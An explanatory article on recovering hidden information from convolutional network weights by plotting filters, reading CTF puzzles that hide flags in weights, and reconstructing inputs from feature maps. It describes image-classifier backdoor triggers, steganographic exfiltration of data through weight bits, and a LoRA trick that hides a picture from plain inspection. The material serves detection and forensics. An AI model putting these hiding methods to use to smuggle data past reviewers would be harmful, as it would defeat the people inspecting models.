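# Recovering hidden information from convolutional network weights by visualising filters and feature maps

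## Convolutional networks and the kinds of information their weights can hold

In Neurovision, a puzzle from the 2019 security competition INS'hAck, contestants received a single file containing a small trained neural network. The write-up *INS'hAck 2019 — Neurovision* shows that solvers could read a line of text by drawing the network's weights as black and white pixels.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the function's inputs, and the rest are biases, which it adds on. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. A convolutional network is a design for images, in which small groups of weights slide across the picture. Such networks read handwritten characters in the 1990s. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates their dominance of computer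 vision from about 2012 to 2020, when another design, the transformer, took over. People share trained networks as files of parameters, and the file format doesn't prevent those parameters from holding information the task doesn't require. Neurovision was an easy case because its network had one layer and no convolutions.

### From image to feature map

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A colour image has three such grids, its red, green and blue channels. A filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights. A convolutional layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map.

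Take a 5×5 image of a bright vertical stripe on a dark ground, and a 3×3 filter for vertical edges:

```
image           filter        feature map     after ReLU

0 1 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 0       1  0 -1       -3  0  3        0  0  3
0 1 1 1 0       1  0 -1       -3  0  3        0  0  3
0 1 1 1 0       1  0 -1       -3  0  3        0  0  3
0 1 1 1 0
```

At the far left, the filter covers pixels 0, 1, 1 in each row. Each row contributes (1×0) + (0×1) + (−1×1) = −1, so the three rows sum to −3. In the middle, the pixels are 1, 1, 1, and the first and last terms cancel, giving 0. At the far right, they are 1, 1, 0, which gives +3. The map is therefore negative where the image brightens from left to right, zero inside the stripe, and positive where the image darkens again. Turning the image on its side makes every entry 0, because the pixels within each row are then equal.

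A filter can be learned from data instead of designed by hand. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* shows this with a smaller example, a 1×2 filter with weights 1 and −1 applied to a 6×8 image. Training starts from random weights, uses only the image and the correct feature map, and reaches 1.04 and −0.93 in ten steps. These two weights amount to a rule for finding vertical edges, and they are far too few to hold the 48-pixel image they were learned from.

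Strictly speaking, the operation is cross-correlation, because true convolution first flips the filter left to right and top to bottom. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the choice doesn't change a trained layer's outputs. But it would matter to someone plotting the filters, because under true convolution any picture in them would appear rotated by 180 degrees.

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the width of the feature map as

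o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where i is the width of the input, k the width of the filter, p the number of zeros added at each edge (padding) and s the number of pixels the filter moves at each step (stride). The brackets mean rounding down. Here (5 + 0 − 3)/1 + 1 = 3, and one ring of zeros around the image would bring the map back to 5×5.

A filter extends through every channel of its input. On a colour image, a 5×5 filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights plus one bias, so a layer of ten such filters has 760 parameters. Each filter produces its own feature map, and the ten maps become the ten channels of the next layer's input. A channel, or a neuron in a layer without filters, is usually called a "unit". Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for position within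 the filter, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. The input channels correspond to colours only in the first layer.

A simple function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. In the example, it erases the left edge of the stripe and keeps the right. Pooling then shrinks each map. Max pooling with a 2×2 window keeps the largest number in each block of four, so small shifts of the image make less difference. ReLU and pooling have no weights, so they cannot store information. Stacking layers widens the patch of the image that affects each number. With two 3×3 layers in a row, each output depends on a 5×5 patch, and units in deeper layers can respond to larger structures.

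The last layers are usually fully connected, meaning every output has a separate weight for every input. In a small network described in course notes from TU Delft, twelve filters turn a 32×32 colour image into a 32×32×12 block, pooling reduces this to 16×16×12, and a fully connected layer converts the result into ten class scores. If the filters are 5×5, the convolutional layer has 912 parameters and the fully connected layer has 30,730.

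The difference comes from the two principles of convolution that *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) identifies: each output depends only on a local patch, and all patches share the same weights. With padding, the 760-parameter layer above turns 3,072 inputs into 10,240 outputs. A fully connected layer of the same dimensions would need over 31 million weights. A neuron connected to every pixel has one weight per pixel, so it can hold a hidden picture at full size, whereas a single 5×5 filter can hold only a small fragment.

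### How many bits a network contains

A common format for a weight is the 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the fraction. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 2^23)

The weight −0.375, for example, equals −1.5 × 2^−2. Its sign bit is 1, its exponent field contains 125, and its fraction field is a 1 followed by 22 zeros. Some of these bits affect the weight far more than others. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns −0.375 into roughly −1.3 × 10^38, which would ruin the network's output. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about 0.00000003. The bits at that end are called the least significant bits, and changing them rarely affects the network's performance.

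Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, used a convolutional network with about 460,000 parameters, each a 32-bit float, to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Its size is

460,000 × 32 = 14,720,000 bits

or 1.84 megabytes. Of these bits, 460,000 are signs, 3.68 million belong to exponents and 10.58 million to fractions. One CIFAR-10 image takes up 32 × 32 × 3 × 8 = 24,576 bits uncompressed, so the file has room for 598 complete images at most, and then only if it does nothing else. The training set contains 50,000 images and is about 83 times as large as the network. Whatever the network retains of its training data, it cannot be a full raw copy.

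File size is only a ceiling, and the task itself may need much less. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, measure what the task needs by asking how far one can disturb the weights before performance suffers. They pick a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data and another, Q, afterwards, and look for the Q that minimises

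(expected loss under Q) + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The loss is the network's error on its training data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and can be read as the length of a code for the weights. The number β sets how much code length counts relative to accuracy. At the minimum, the divergence is the information in the weights for that β. A weight that can take almost any value without changing the loss doesn't need to be specified precisely, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

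This slack can hold a payload, which is data that someone has hidden in a model's parameters. The measure counts only information about the task, so it assigns zero to digits that do not affect the task, even if they encode a readable message. A network's capacity for hidden data is the number of bits or images it can hold before its performance on its own task suffers, and it depends on this slack as well as on the size of the file.

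### Weights and activations

A weight keeps its value whether or not the network is running. An activation is a number that a layer computes from an input, such as one entry of a feature map. Achille and colleagues describe the weights as a representation of past data, the training set, and the activations as a representation of new data. In the worked example, the filter's nine numbers are the same for every image, while the row −3, 0, 3 depends on both the filter and the stripe.

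Investigators looking for hidden content need to distinguish feature maps from the weights themselves, because a face in the photograph they feed in can show up in a feature map but not in a plot of the weights.

Some of the information in the weights is hard to find without running the network. Voss and colleagues compare weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and neurons to its variables. Someone who reads only the instructions can see every operation but may have little idea what the variables stand for.

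### Four kinds of content

Most of what training leaves in the weights is features, which are patterns that help with the task. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows the 32 first-layer filters of a digit-reading network, which look like edges in various orientations. In AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest made convolutional networks popular, one first-layer filter responds to a round green spot on red and another to a diagonal red strip on blue. According to Li and colleagues, deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes and letters. Such features reflect the training images as a whole and don't identify individual images.

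A rule learned from the labels is more specific. Suppose someone labels pictures according to whether they contain a small cross, trains a network on them and hands over the network without explaining the labels. Training has moved the weights towards the rule, or towards something that matches it on the training images, so the weights hold the rule in some form, though not in any single weight. A network can also learn a trojan, or backdoor, from its labels. For example, an attacker adds some images with a yellow square in the corner to the training set and labels them all "dog". The trained network then behaves normally unless an image contains a yellow square, which is called the trigger.

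Models can also store training images in their parameters without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues point out that two older methods, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, store some of their training examples this way. In 2017 they knew of no comparable leak of specific examples from ordinary deep networks, but researchers have since reconstructed recognisable training images from some trained classifiers.

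Data deliberately written into a network's weights need not relate to the network's task. Song and colleagues study a supplier of training code who never sees the customer's data, but whose code hides part of it in the finished model, for instance in the least significant bits of the parameters. OpenMined's *Neural Networks as Steganographic Vehicles* describes a hypothetical employee who uploads a harmless-looking network whose parameters encode company secrets.

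These kinds of information are not perfectly distinct. One method in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* adds meaningless images to the training set and gives them labels that encode the secret, so that ordinary training stores it in the weights. The secret is a planted payload, but the network learns these labels the same way it learns any others. Someone who recovers a training image from a file may also be unable to tell from the image alone whether it was stored by accident.

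### White-box access, covert channels and steganography

White-box access means being able to read all of a model's parameters. A person with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which may be no more than a class label. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street gave solvers a complete network, including its weights, whereas many such puzzles offer only a black box. Someone with white-box access can plot the filters, record every feature map for any input, calculate how each pixel affects a chosen unit, and edit weights to see what changes. The model file does not include the training data or the temporary values from training.

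The term "covert channel" comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson considered how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. He distinguished storage that both the program and its owner can access, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the load of the machine. Malicious training code poses the same problem, because the trained model, like the bill, is a legitimate output that can have extra information encoded in it. Lampson thought a strict format could limit the leakage through a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, whereas the CIFAR-10 network above has 14.72 million parameters that could hold information.

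Under his wording, a weight file would therefore be a legitimate channel put to bad use. Later usage is broader. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines a *covert channel* as an unintended or unauthorised channel that two cooperating parties use to exchange information against the system's security policy, without either exceeding its access rights. NIST's *covert storage channel*, in which one party writes to a storage location and another reads it later, is even closer to the case of weights. Applied to models, the term means passing data through a weight file that is not meant to carry it.

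NIST defines steganography as communication that conceals its own existence, whereas cryptography conceals only the meaning. Neurovision's text would not meet that definition, because anyone who plots the weights can see it. In the classic example that does, described by OpenMined, the sender replaces the last bit of every colour value in an image file with a bit of the message, and the picture looks the same as before. If the sender encrypts the message first, even a reader who extracts the right bits sees what looks like random noise.

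## Looking at the weights directly as images

An investigator who has a model file can display its weights as images without running the network or having any training data. The method takes a few lines of code and works best on weights that multiply pixels directly.

### The plotting procedure

A model file stores the model's parameters as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. The investigator starts by listing the tensors' names and shapes. Many model files come from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch. Keras has often used HDF5, a format that keeps arrays in nested groups. A PyTorch file is a Zip archive with an index of tensor names and shapes.

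Reading an untrusted file as plain data is safer than loading it as a model. PyTorch's index uses Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), Keras has had a different problem, in which a malicious HDF5 file can make it read other files on the user's computer and copy their bytes into the model's tensors. If the user saves the model again and shares it, those bytes go with it. Loading the model is also unnecessary for reading its weights. In *Hefty Secrets*, a write-up of a puzzle from the 2026 security competition ApoorvCTF, the solver didn't have PyTorch, so they disassembled the index and read the raw 32-bit numbers with a general array library.

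A layer has one bias per output, so the number of biases shows which dimension of the weight tensor is the output dimension. A Keras layer with a 128×26 weight tensor and 26 biases has 128 inputs and 26 outputs, and a PyTorch layer with a 256×64 weight tensor and 256 biases has 64 inputs and 256 outputs.

Next, the investigator picks a tensor and arranges it in two dimensions. If a fully connected unit takes pixels as its inputs, its weights fold into rows as wide as the input image. A convolutional filter gives one small square, or tile, for each input channel. The last step before plotting is to convert the weights to grey levels:

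grey = 255 × (w − min) / (max − min)

The smallest weight becomes black and the largest white. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture 2*, use a toy classifier for images of four pixels, in which the unit for "cat" has the weights on the left:

```
weights         grey levels

0.2  -0.5        71    0
0.1   2.0        61  255
```

The plot shows at a glance that this unit responds more strongly to images with a bright lower right corner. But the scaling is sensitive to extreme values. If the same tensor also contained a weight of 20, these four weights would all fall between grey levels 0 and 31, and the pattern would be hard to see. Rescaling each filter separately reduces this problem, but it makes weak and strong filters look equally strong.

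### Why some layers look like pictures

When a unit takes pixels as its inputs, a plot of its weights shows what it detects. Among all images with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that gives the unit the largest weighted sum is proportional to its weights. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain that the neuron responds most when the input looks like its weight matrix.

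In the first layer of a convolutional network, the three input channels are red, green and blue, so the three tiles of a filter combine into one colour picture that people can read. Larger filters are also easier to read. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, point out that AlexNet's first-layer filters, at 11×11 pixels, are large enough to show distinct patterns. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Lecture 8*, list 7×7 filters for several later networks, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

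A fully connected layer on raw pixels gives much larger pictures. The classifier that Li and colleagues describe for 32×32 colour images has a 10×3,072 weight matrix, and each of its ten rows can be reshaped into a 32×32 colour picture, called a template. Johnson (2019) shows that the template for "horse" has two heads, because a single template has to match every horse in the training set, whichever way it faces, and so blends them. Training on only one picture would avoid this blending.

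### Three puzzles with messages in the weights

The Neurovision file from INS'hAck 2019 was close to that extreme case. The network flattened a 68×218 image into a list and fed it to one output unit, followed by a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The unit had one weight per pixel, 14,824 in all. According to *INS'hAck 2019 — Neurovision (Misc 206pts)*, the weights all had the same absolute value, about 0.0000426, and differed only in sign. Arranging them in 68 rows of 218, with negative weights black and positive weights white, produced the "flag", the text that proves a contestant has solved the puzzle.

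The code printed in the write-up rescales each weight with 255 × (w + 1) / 2, which suits weights that run from −1 to 1. It turns these weights into about 127.49 and 127.51. The code then drops the fraction, so both become 127 and the picture would be a uniform grey. The minimum-to-maximum formula maps them to 0 and 255 instead.

According to the write-up, the pattern comes from overfitting on a single image, and the mathematics supports this. When a single unit trains on one picture, each step changes every weight in proportion to its pixel. If the weights start at zero, they become a scaled copy of the picture. The second solution relies on the same proportionality. This method starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the network's output. For this network, every adjustment is a multiple of the weights, so the text gradually emerges from the noise.

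The network stored a 14,824-bit black and white picture in 14,824 floating-point weights, or one bit per 32-bit weight. It was also conspicuous, because training on varied images normally leaves weights of many different sizes. Counting the distinct values would have raised suspicion even before anyone displayed the weights as an image.

The ApoorvCTF puzzle, also called Hefty Secrets, split its message between two files, a base model and an adapter. The adapter used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to train an existing model further. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. Merging the adapter into the model means computing

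W_merged = W + BA

In this puzzle, W was 256×256, B was 256×64 and A was 64×256. Each entry of BA is the dot product of a row of B and a column of A, a sum of 64 products. Together, B and A contain 32,768 numbers, half as many as W. Practical adapters often have a much smaller inner dimension than 64, which keeps their files small.

The tensor names showed that the adapter applied only to the second layer. LoRA files often multiply BA by a scaling factor, so *Hefty Secrets* tried several. A factor of 1 turned almost every merged value into 0 or 1. Drawing the values above 0.5 as pixels gave readable text in rows 122 to 140. A second write-up, JayJayTee's *ApoorvCTF 4.0*, counted about 2,239 nonzero values among the 65,536, all in a band 24 rows tall.

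Neither file showed anything when plotted alone. A puzzle maker can get this effect by choosing a picture M and two noisy matrices B and A, then storing W = M − BA as the base weights. The picture appears only when someone adds BA back to W, which cancels the noise.

The base file would still have looked odd to someone who calculated the rank of W. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. BA has a rank of at most 64, and a picture with 24 non-blank rows has a rank of at most 24, so their difference, W, has a rank of at most 88, apart from rounding errors. A 256×256 matrix of independent random numbers would almost certainly have a rank of 256.

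Plotting the weights would have helped little with Model Heist, a puzzle from the 2026 TexSAW competition. Satria (2026), in *TexSAW 2026*, listed the tensors of a Keras file and noticed a layer named "secret_layer" with a 128×26 weight tensor. He then wrote a script that flattened each layer's weights, multiplied them by a scale factor, rounded them to whole numbers and took the remainder after division by 256. Each result is a byte, a number from 0 to 255, which can stand for a character. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.116 becomes 116, the code for the letter "t".

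The script tried six factors on the weights and biases of four layers and searched for text in the competition's known flag format. It found the flag in the secret layer at a factor of 1,000. A chance match is implausible, because random bytes would match the format's seven opening characters at a given position only about once in 7 × 10^16 tries. The flag's 26 characters match the tensor's 26 columns, so the message may fill exactly one row. On a plot, it would appear as a faint stripe at most, and nobody could read the letters from its shades of grey.

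These examples are puzzles designed to be solved. The organisers supplied hints, such as a telling layer name or a fixed format to search for, whereas someone really trying to hide data would have every reason to encrypt it and leave out the hints. None of the write-ups checks whether the network could still do a useful job. The puzzles show that a weight file can carry a message and that a plot sometimes reveals it, but not how often a plot would expose a real payload. Plots can still matter outside competitions. In the correlated encoding of Song and colleagues, training pushes the weights towards secret pixel values, and the resulting weights can also be read as a picture.

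### Why deeper filters look like noise

Learned features are much harder to see beyond the first layer. Fleuret plots part of AlexNet's second layer, which has 192 filters with 64 channels each. His slide has room for 300 of the resulting 12,288 tiles, each 5×5 pixels, and he finds it difficult to tell what the filters do. Farhadi and Pratt show the second and third layers of a smaller network and comment that such plots are "not that interesting".

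The problem is worse in modern networks, because many of their filters are only 3×3. A layer of these filters with 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 65,536 tiles of nine pixels each. Nine pixels can show little more than a dot or a change from light to dark.

The order of the tiles has no meaning either. Swapping two filters in one layer, along with the matching input channels of the next, changes the plot of the second layer but not the network's outputs. Neighbouring tiles therefore need not have anything in common. Their relative brightness is also partly arbitrary. With ReLU between the layers, doubling a filter's weights and bias and halving the next layer's weights on its output leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

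Finally, filters in deeper layers take channels from the previous layer as input, not pixels. A bright spot in tile 87 means the unit responds to channel 87 at that position, which is uninformative without knowing what channel 87 detects. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that the non-linear functions between layers can make reading the weights directly misleading.

An investigator should therefore expect noise in deep layers and cannot treat it as a sign of hidden data. Plotting those layers can still be worthwhile, because a picture can be written into any sufficiently large tensor. The text in Hefty Secrets was in a layer whose inputs were not pixels, and it was readable because someone had written it across the matrix as a picture.

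Some deep filters have recognisable shapes. In a depthwise layer, which several recent designs use, each filter covers a single input channel, so there is only one tile to look at. *Unveiling the Unseen* reports clustering millions of these filters from many models. In every layer, the patterns fell into a few groups, most of which resembled a difference of Gaussians (a soft spot with a contrasting ring) or its derivatives. Babaiee and colleagues report that these groups contain over 95% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 and over 90% of those in its predecessor, ConvNeXt.

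Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) found in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* that most depthwise filters are close to ax + b, where x is one of eight patterns and a and b are numbers. This could help in a search for hidden data, since a filter far from all eight patterns would deserve a closer look, though ordinary training could also produce such a filter. A plot of a depthwise filter still doesn't show what its input channel represents.

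### Making hidden layers readable

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues offer three remedies. One is to label each channel with a feature visualisation, a synthetic image that strongly activates it, placed beside the corresponding tile. In their analogy with a compiled program, these images serve as variable names. For instance, a tile next to a picture of a curve shows where that curve would raise the unit's activation and where it would lower it.

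The same technique can summarise all the channels at one position of a filter. For a unit in Google's InceptionV1 network that detects cars, this produces pictures of windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. It works less well if one position responds to several unrelated things, because a single picture can't show them all. The labels may also be hard to understand. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that in this case the method only moves the problem from the weights to the features.

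Labelling every channel also takes a lot of space. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, condenses the channels instead. Take a 5×5 filter with hundreds of input channels and write its weights as a matrix V, with 25 rows for the positions and one column per channel. The factorisation looks for two smaller matrices such that

V ≈ PF

where P has 25 rows and three columns, and F has three rows and one column per channel. Each row of F is a mixture of channels, and each column of P shows where in the filter that mixture matters. Colouring the three columns of P red, green and blue turns the whole filter into one 5×5 picture. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers. Weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version that applies the restriction to only one of the two factors.

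The order of the channels does not affect the picture, so this method removes one obstacle to reading deep filters. It also lets an investigator compare many units quickly. Voss and colleagues used it to spot "weight banding", horizontal stripes that fill the last convolutional layers of networks that end by averaging each feature map into a single number. Someone who had not seen these stripes before could mistake them for a planted pattern.

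NMF discards detail. Three mixtures rarely capture everything in hundreds of channels, and one mixture can combine features that do opposite things. Separate factorisations also use different mixtures, which makes it hard to piece together a view of the whole network. Voss and colleagues' alternative is to inspect only the largest weights, but this leaves out a long tail of small weights whose importance they don't know. Both approaches could miss a payload hidden in the small weights.

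*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies another factorisation, singular value decomposition, to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The analysis needs no dataset, which helps an investigator who has only the model file.

The third remedy is to compose weights across layers, which links a deep unit to inputs that are easier to interpret. If one layer multiplies its input by W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, together they multiply the original input by W₂W₁. Voss and colleagues call these products expanded weights. The same operation was exact for the merge in Hefty Secrets because LoRA has no non-linear function between A and B. In a convolutional network, however, composition ignores the ReLU between layers or replaces it with a linear approximation.

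The results can still be informative. One InceptionV1 unit combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights show that it responds to an absence of colour at the centre of its patch, while its direct weights show only that it uses those detectors.

Composition fails when the non-linear function matters. Suppose two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output unit adds them. The output is |x|, so it responds to both positive and negative inputs. But the expanded weight is (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, as if x had no effect. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the expanded weights of units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, because these units respond whichever side the fine texture is on.

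Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. Their bilinear layers have no ReLU and instead multiply pairs of weighted sums. They show that each output then has the form

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern called an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ sets how strongly it raises or lowers the output. Because the response is squared, a pattern and its negative give the same response and no longer cancel. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the patterns can be drawn as images the same size as the input. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 pick out its top stroke and its lower part. In networks trained without any measure against overfitting, the patterns instead concentrate on a few outlying pixels.

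Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a public challenge to work out a network's secret labelling rule. The network output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. In a bilinear network trained on this task, the leading eigenvector matched the target image, and they could extract the rule from the weights alone. But the method did not work on the challenge's original architecture.

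## Reading feature maps and reconstructing inputs from them

When a network processes an ordinary photograph, most of the structure in its feature maps comes from the photograph, but with a carefully chosen input, all of it can come from the weights.

### Capturing and plotting the maps

Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Visualize Filters and Feature Maps in Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a simple procedure for VGG16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights. The user loads the trained network and defines a second model that shares its input and weights but stops at a chosen layer. They then resize a photograph to 224×224 pixels, scale its values as the network requires and run the shortened model on it. The first layer produces a 224×224×64 block of numbers, which the tutorial shows as an 8×8 grid of greyscale images. For a photograph of a robin, these look like 64 versions of the photograph,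 some emphasising lines and others the bird or its background.

The shortened model can have several outputs, and the tutorial takes one from each of VGG16's five blocks. From the first block to the last, the maps shrink from 224×224 to 14×14 and their number grows from 64 to 512. The tutorial plots only 64 maps per block, which is enough for a demonstration, but a search for hidden content should cover them all. The plotting code also rescales each map separately, which hides differences in strength between maps, as it does for filters, so it helps to record each map's largest value.

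### Silent channels, selective channels and blank images

A channel "fires" when its activation is above zero after ReLU. A channel that never fires on thousands of varied images may just be poorly trained. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found fewer "dead" features in the first layer of an AlexNet-like network after they reduced its filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and its stride from 4 to 2. But a silent channel could also be a detector for a trigger that none of the test images contains. Someone could also hide information in the next layer's weights for that channel, because those weights are multiplied by zero on ordinary images and can take any values without affecting the output.

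For a channel that fires rarely, it helps to rank many images by its strongest response and look at the top few. Zeiler and Fergus used the top nine. To find which part of an image a channel responded to, they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the channel's total activation at each position. The activation dropped when the square covered that part. The most active channel isn't always the one with the most effect on the classifier's output. In one photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

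Deep layers normally contain detectors for things like dog faces, so selectivity alone is not suspicious. But in a network meant to classify animals, a channel that fires only on a small yellow square would deserve a closer look.

Feeding the network a blank image, in which every value is zero after preprocessing, ensures that nothing in the feature maps comes from a photograph. Each first-layer map then equals its filter's bias everywhere, or zero if the bias is negative and ReLU follows. Deeper convolutional maps are flat in the middle, because every patch there is the same. Zero padding produces a frame around the edge, which widens with depth and can eventually fill the map, so the test works best in early layers. If a word or a face appeared in the flat region, it would have to come from parameters tied to particular positions, such as a fully connected layer or a separate bias for each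 pixel. VGG16's preprocessing subtracts an average colour from each pixel, so a black picture does not reach the first layer as zeros.

### Reading a filter with a single bright pixel

Adding one bright pixel to the blank image copies the filter itself into the feature map. For a k×k filter w with bias b, a stride of 1 and no padding, the layer computes

y[i, j] = b + Σ w[u, v] × x[i + u, j + v]

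where x is the image and the sum runs over all u and v from 0 to k − 1. Suppose x is 1 at position (p, q) and 0 everywhere else. The only term that can survive is the one with i + u = p and j + v = q, so

y[i, j] = b + w[p − i, q − j]

wherever those indices fall inside the filter, and y[i, j] = b elsewhere. As i and j increase, the indices of w decrease. Moving right or down in the map therefore means moving left or up in the filter, and the map shows the filter rotated by 180 degrees:

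```
image           filter      feature map (b = 0)

0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       1 2 3       9 8 7
0 0 1 0 0       4 5 6       6 5 4
0 0 0 0 0       7 8 9       3 2 1
0 0 0 0 0
```

The sliding filter first touches the pixel with its lower right corner, so that corner's weight lands in the upper left of the map.

If a colour image is blank except for one pixel that is bright only in red, the layer's feature maps show the red weights of every filter. Three such images, one for each colour channel, and a completely blank image would give all 1,792 parameters of VGG16's first layer, provided the investigator can record values before ReLU. Someone who has the weights file could plot the weights directly, but the single-pixel test is still a useful check because it shows the filters the network actually applies, including any changes the code makes when it loads the weights, such as merging an adapter.

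The operations around the filter make the readout harder:

- The bias shifts every entry by the same amount. Subtracting the response to a blank image removes it.
- ReLU erases every entry where b + w is negative. A second image with a pixel of −1 gives b − w instead, and if b is not negative, at least one of the two readings is intact. If b is negative, the pixel has to be bright enough to outweigh it. A pixel of brightness a gives b + aw, so readings at two brightnesses are enough to work out both b and w.
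- A stride of s skips weights, because the map then contains only w[p − si, q − sj]. With AlexNet's 11×11 filters and stride of 4, one pixel reveals at most nine of a tile's 121 weights. Sixteen pixel positions, in a 4×4 square, reveal them all.
- Max pooling does the most damage. A weight appears only if it is the largest value in one of its blocks, and the most negative weight never is. Moving the pixel changes the blocks and a dark pixel brings out negative weights, but a middling weight with more extreme neighbours can stay hidden.

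The method shows individual filters clearly only in the first layer, because responses in deeper layers mix many filters. With white-box access, an investigator can directly feed a deeper layer an artificial feature map that is zero except for one entry. Fully connected layers are much slower to read this way. Each single-pixel image reveals only one weight per unit, so recovering the Neurovision text would take 14,824 images.

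### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation in a deep layer. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the trained network's operations in reverse:

1. Run the photograph through the network. For each block in each max-pooling layer, record which position held the largest value. These records are called switches.
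2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo any pooling by putting each value back where its switch points and filling the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Apply ReLU, so that the reconstructed maps contain no negative numbers.
5. Apply the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an image.

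The flip in step 5 cancels the rotation in the single-pixel readout, so one activation produces an upright copy of its filter in the layer below.

In their network, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to text and textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

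The deconvnet positions features using switches taken from the photograph, so each projection resembles a piece of that photograph even if the chosen activation contains little of that detail. The resemblance therefore can't prove what the activation contains. Later methods try to reconstruct the image from a layer's activations alone.

### Searching for an image with the same activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat the reconstruction as a search. Let Φ(x) be all the activations of a chosen layer for an image x. Given the activations Φ(x₀) of an unknown image x₀, feature inversion looks for the x that minimises

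‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)

The first term is zero when x produces exactly the recorded activations. The second, the regulariser, penalises images that look unnatural. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent, as training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. Replacing the first term with a reward for activating one unit gives feature visualisation.

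The regulariser matters because ReLU and max pooling discard information, so many images can share the same activations. With a weak regulariser, Mahendran and Vedaldi could still match the deep activations closely, but the resulting images barely resembled natural ones.

"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" tested its reconstruction method on 100 photographs and each stage of a close copy of AlexNet. The reported error measures the distance between the activations of the original and the reconstruction, so a low error doesn't guarantee that the two images look alike. The final layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, but its reconstructions were among the least faithful. Those for a photograph of a flamingo contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes.

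### Decoders trained to reverse a network

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, a decoder, which they trained to predict images from activations. Once trained, it needed about 5 milliseconds per image, against about 6 seconds for the search. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the best answer by that measure is

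f(φ) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ]

This reconstruction is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations φ, weighted by how likely each one is. Details that the activations determine stay sharp, and other details blur.

The two methods gave different impressions of AlexNet's deeper layers:

| Layer of AlexNet | Numbers in its output | Activation error of the search | Image from the search | Image from the decoder |
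|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional, after pooling | 69,984 | 20.3% | Almost the original | Very close to the original |
| Fifth convolutional, after pooling | 9,216 | 19.0% | Recognisable but fuzzy | Similar, without fine detail |
| First fully connected | 4,096 | 18.7% | Similar parts, rearranged | Blurred, with colours and rough positions |
| Last fully connected | 1,000 | 8.5% | Some recognisable parts | Blurred, with colours and rough positions |

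The input image has 154,587 values. Searching for an image whose features matched those in the last layers failed to recover the input's colours and the positions of objects. A decoder trained to reconstruct the input from the same layers recovered both, so those layers still contained the information.

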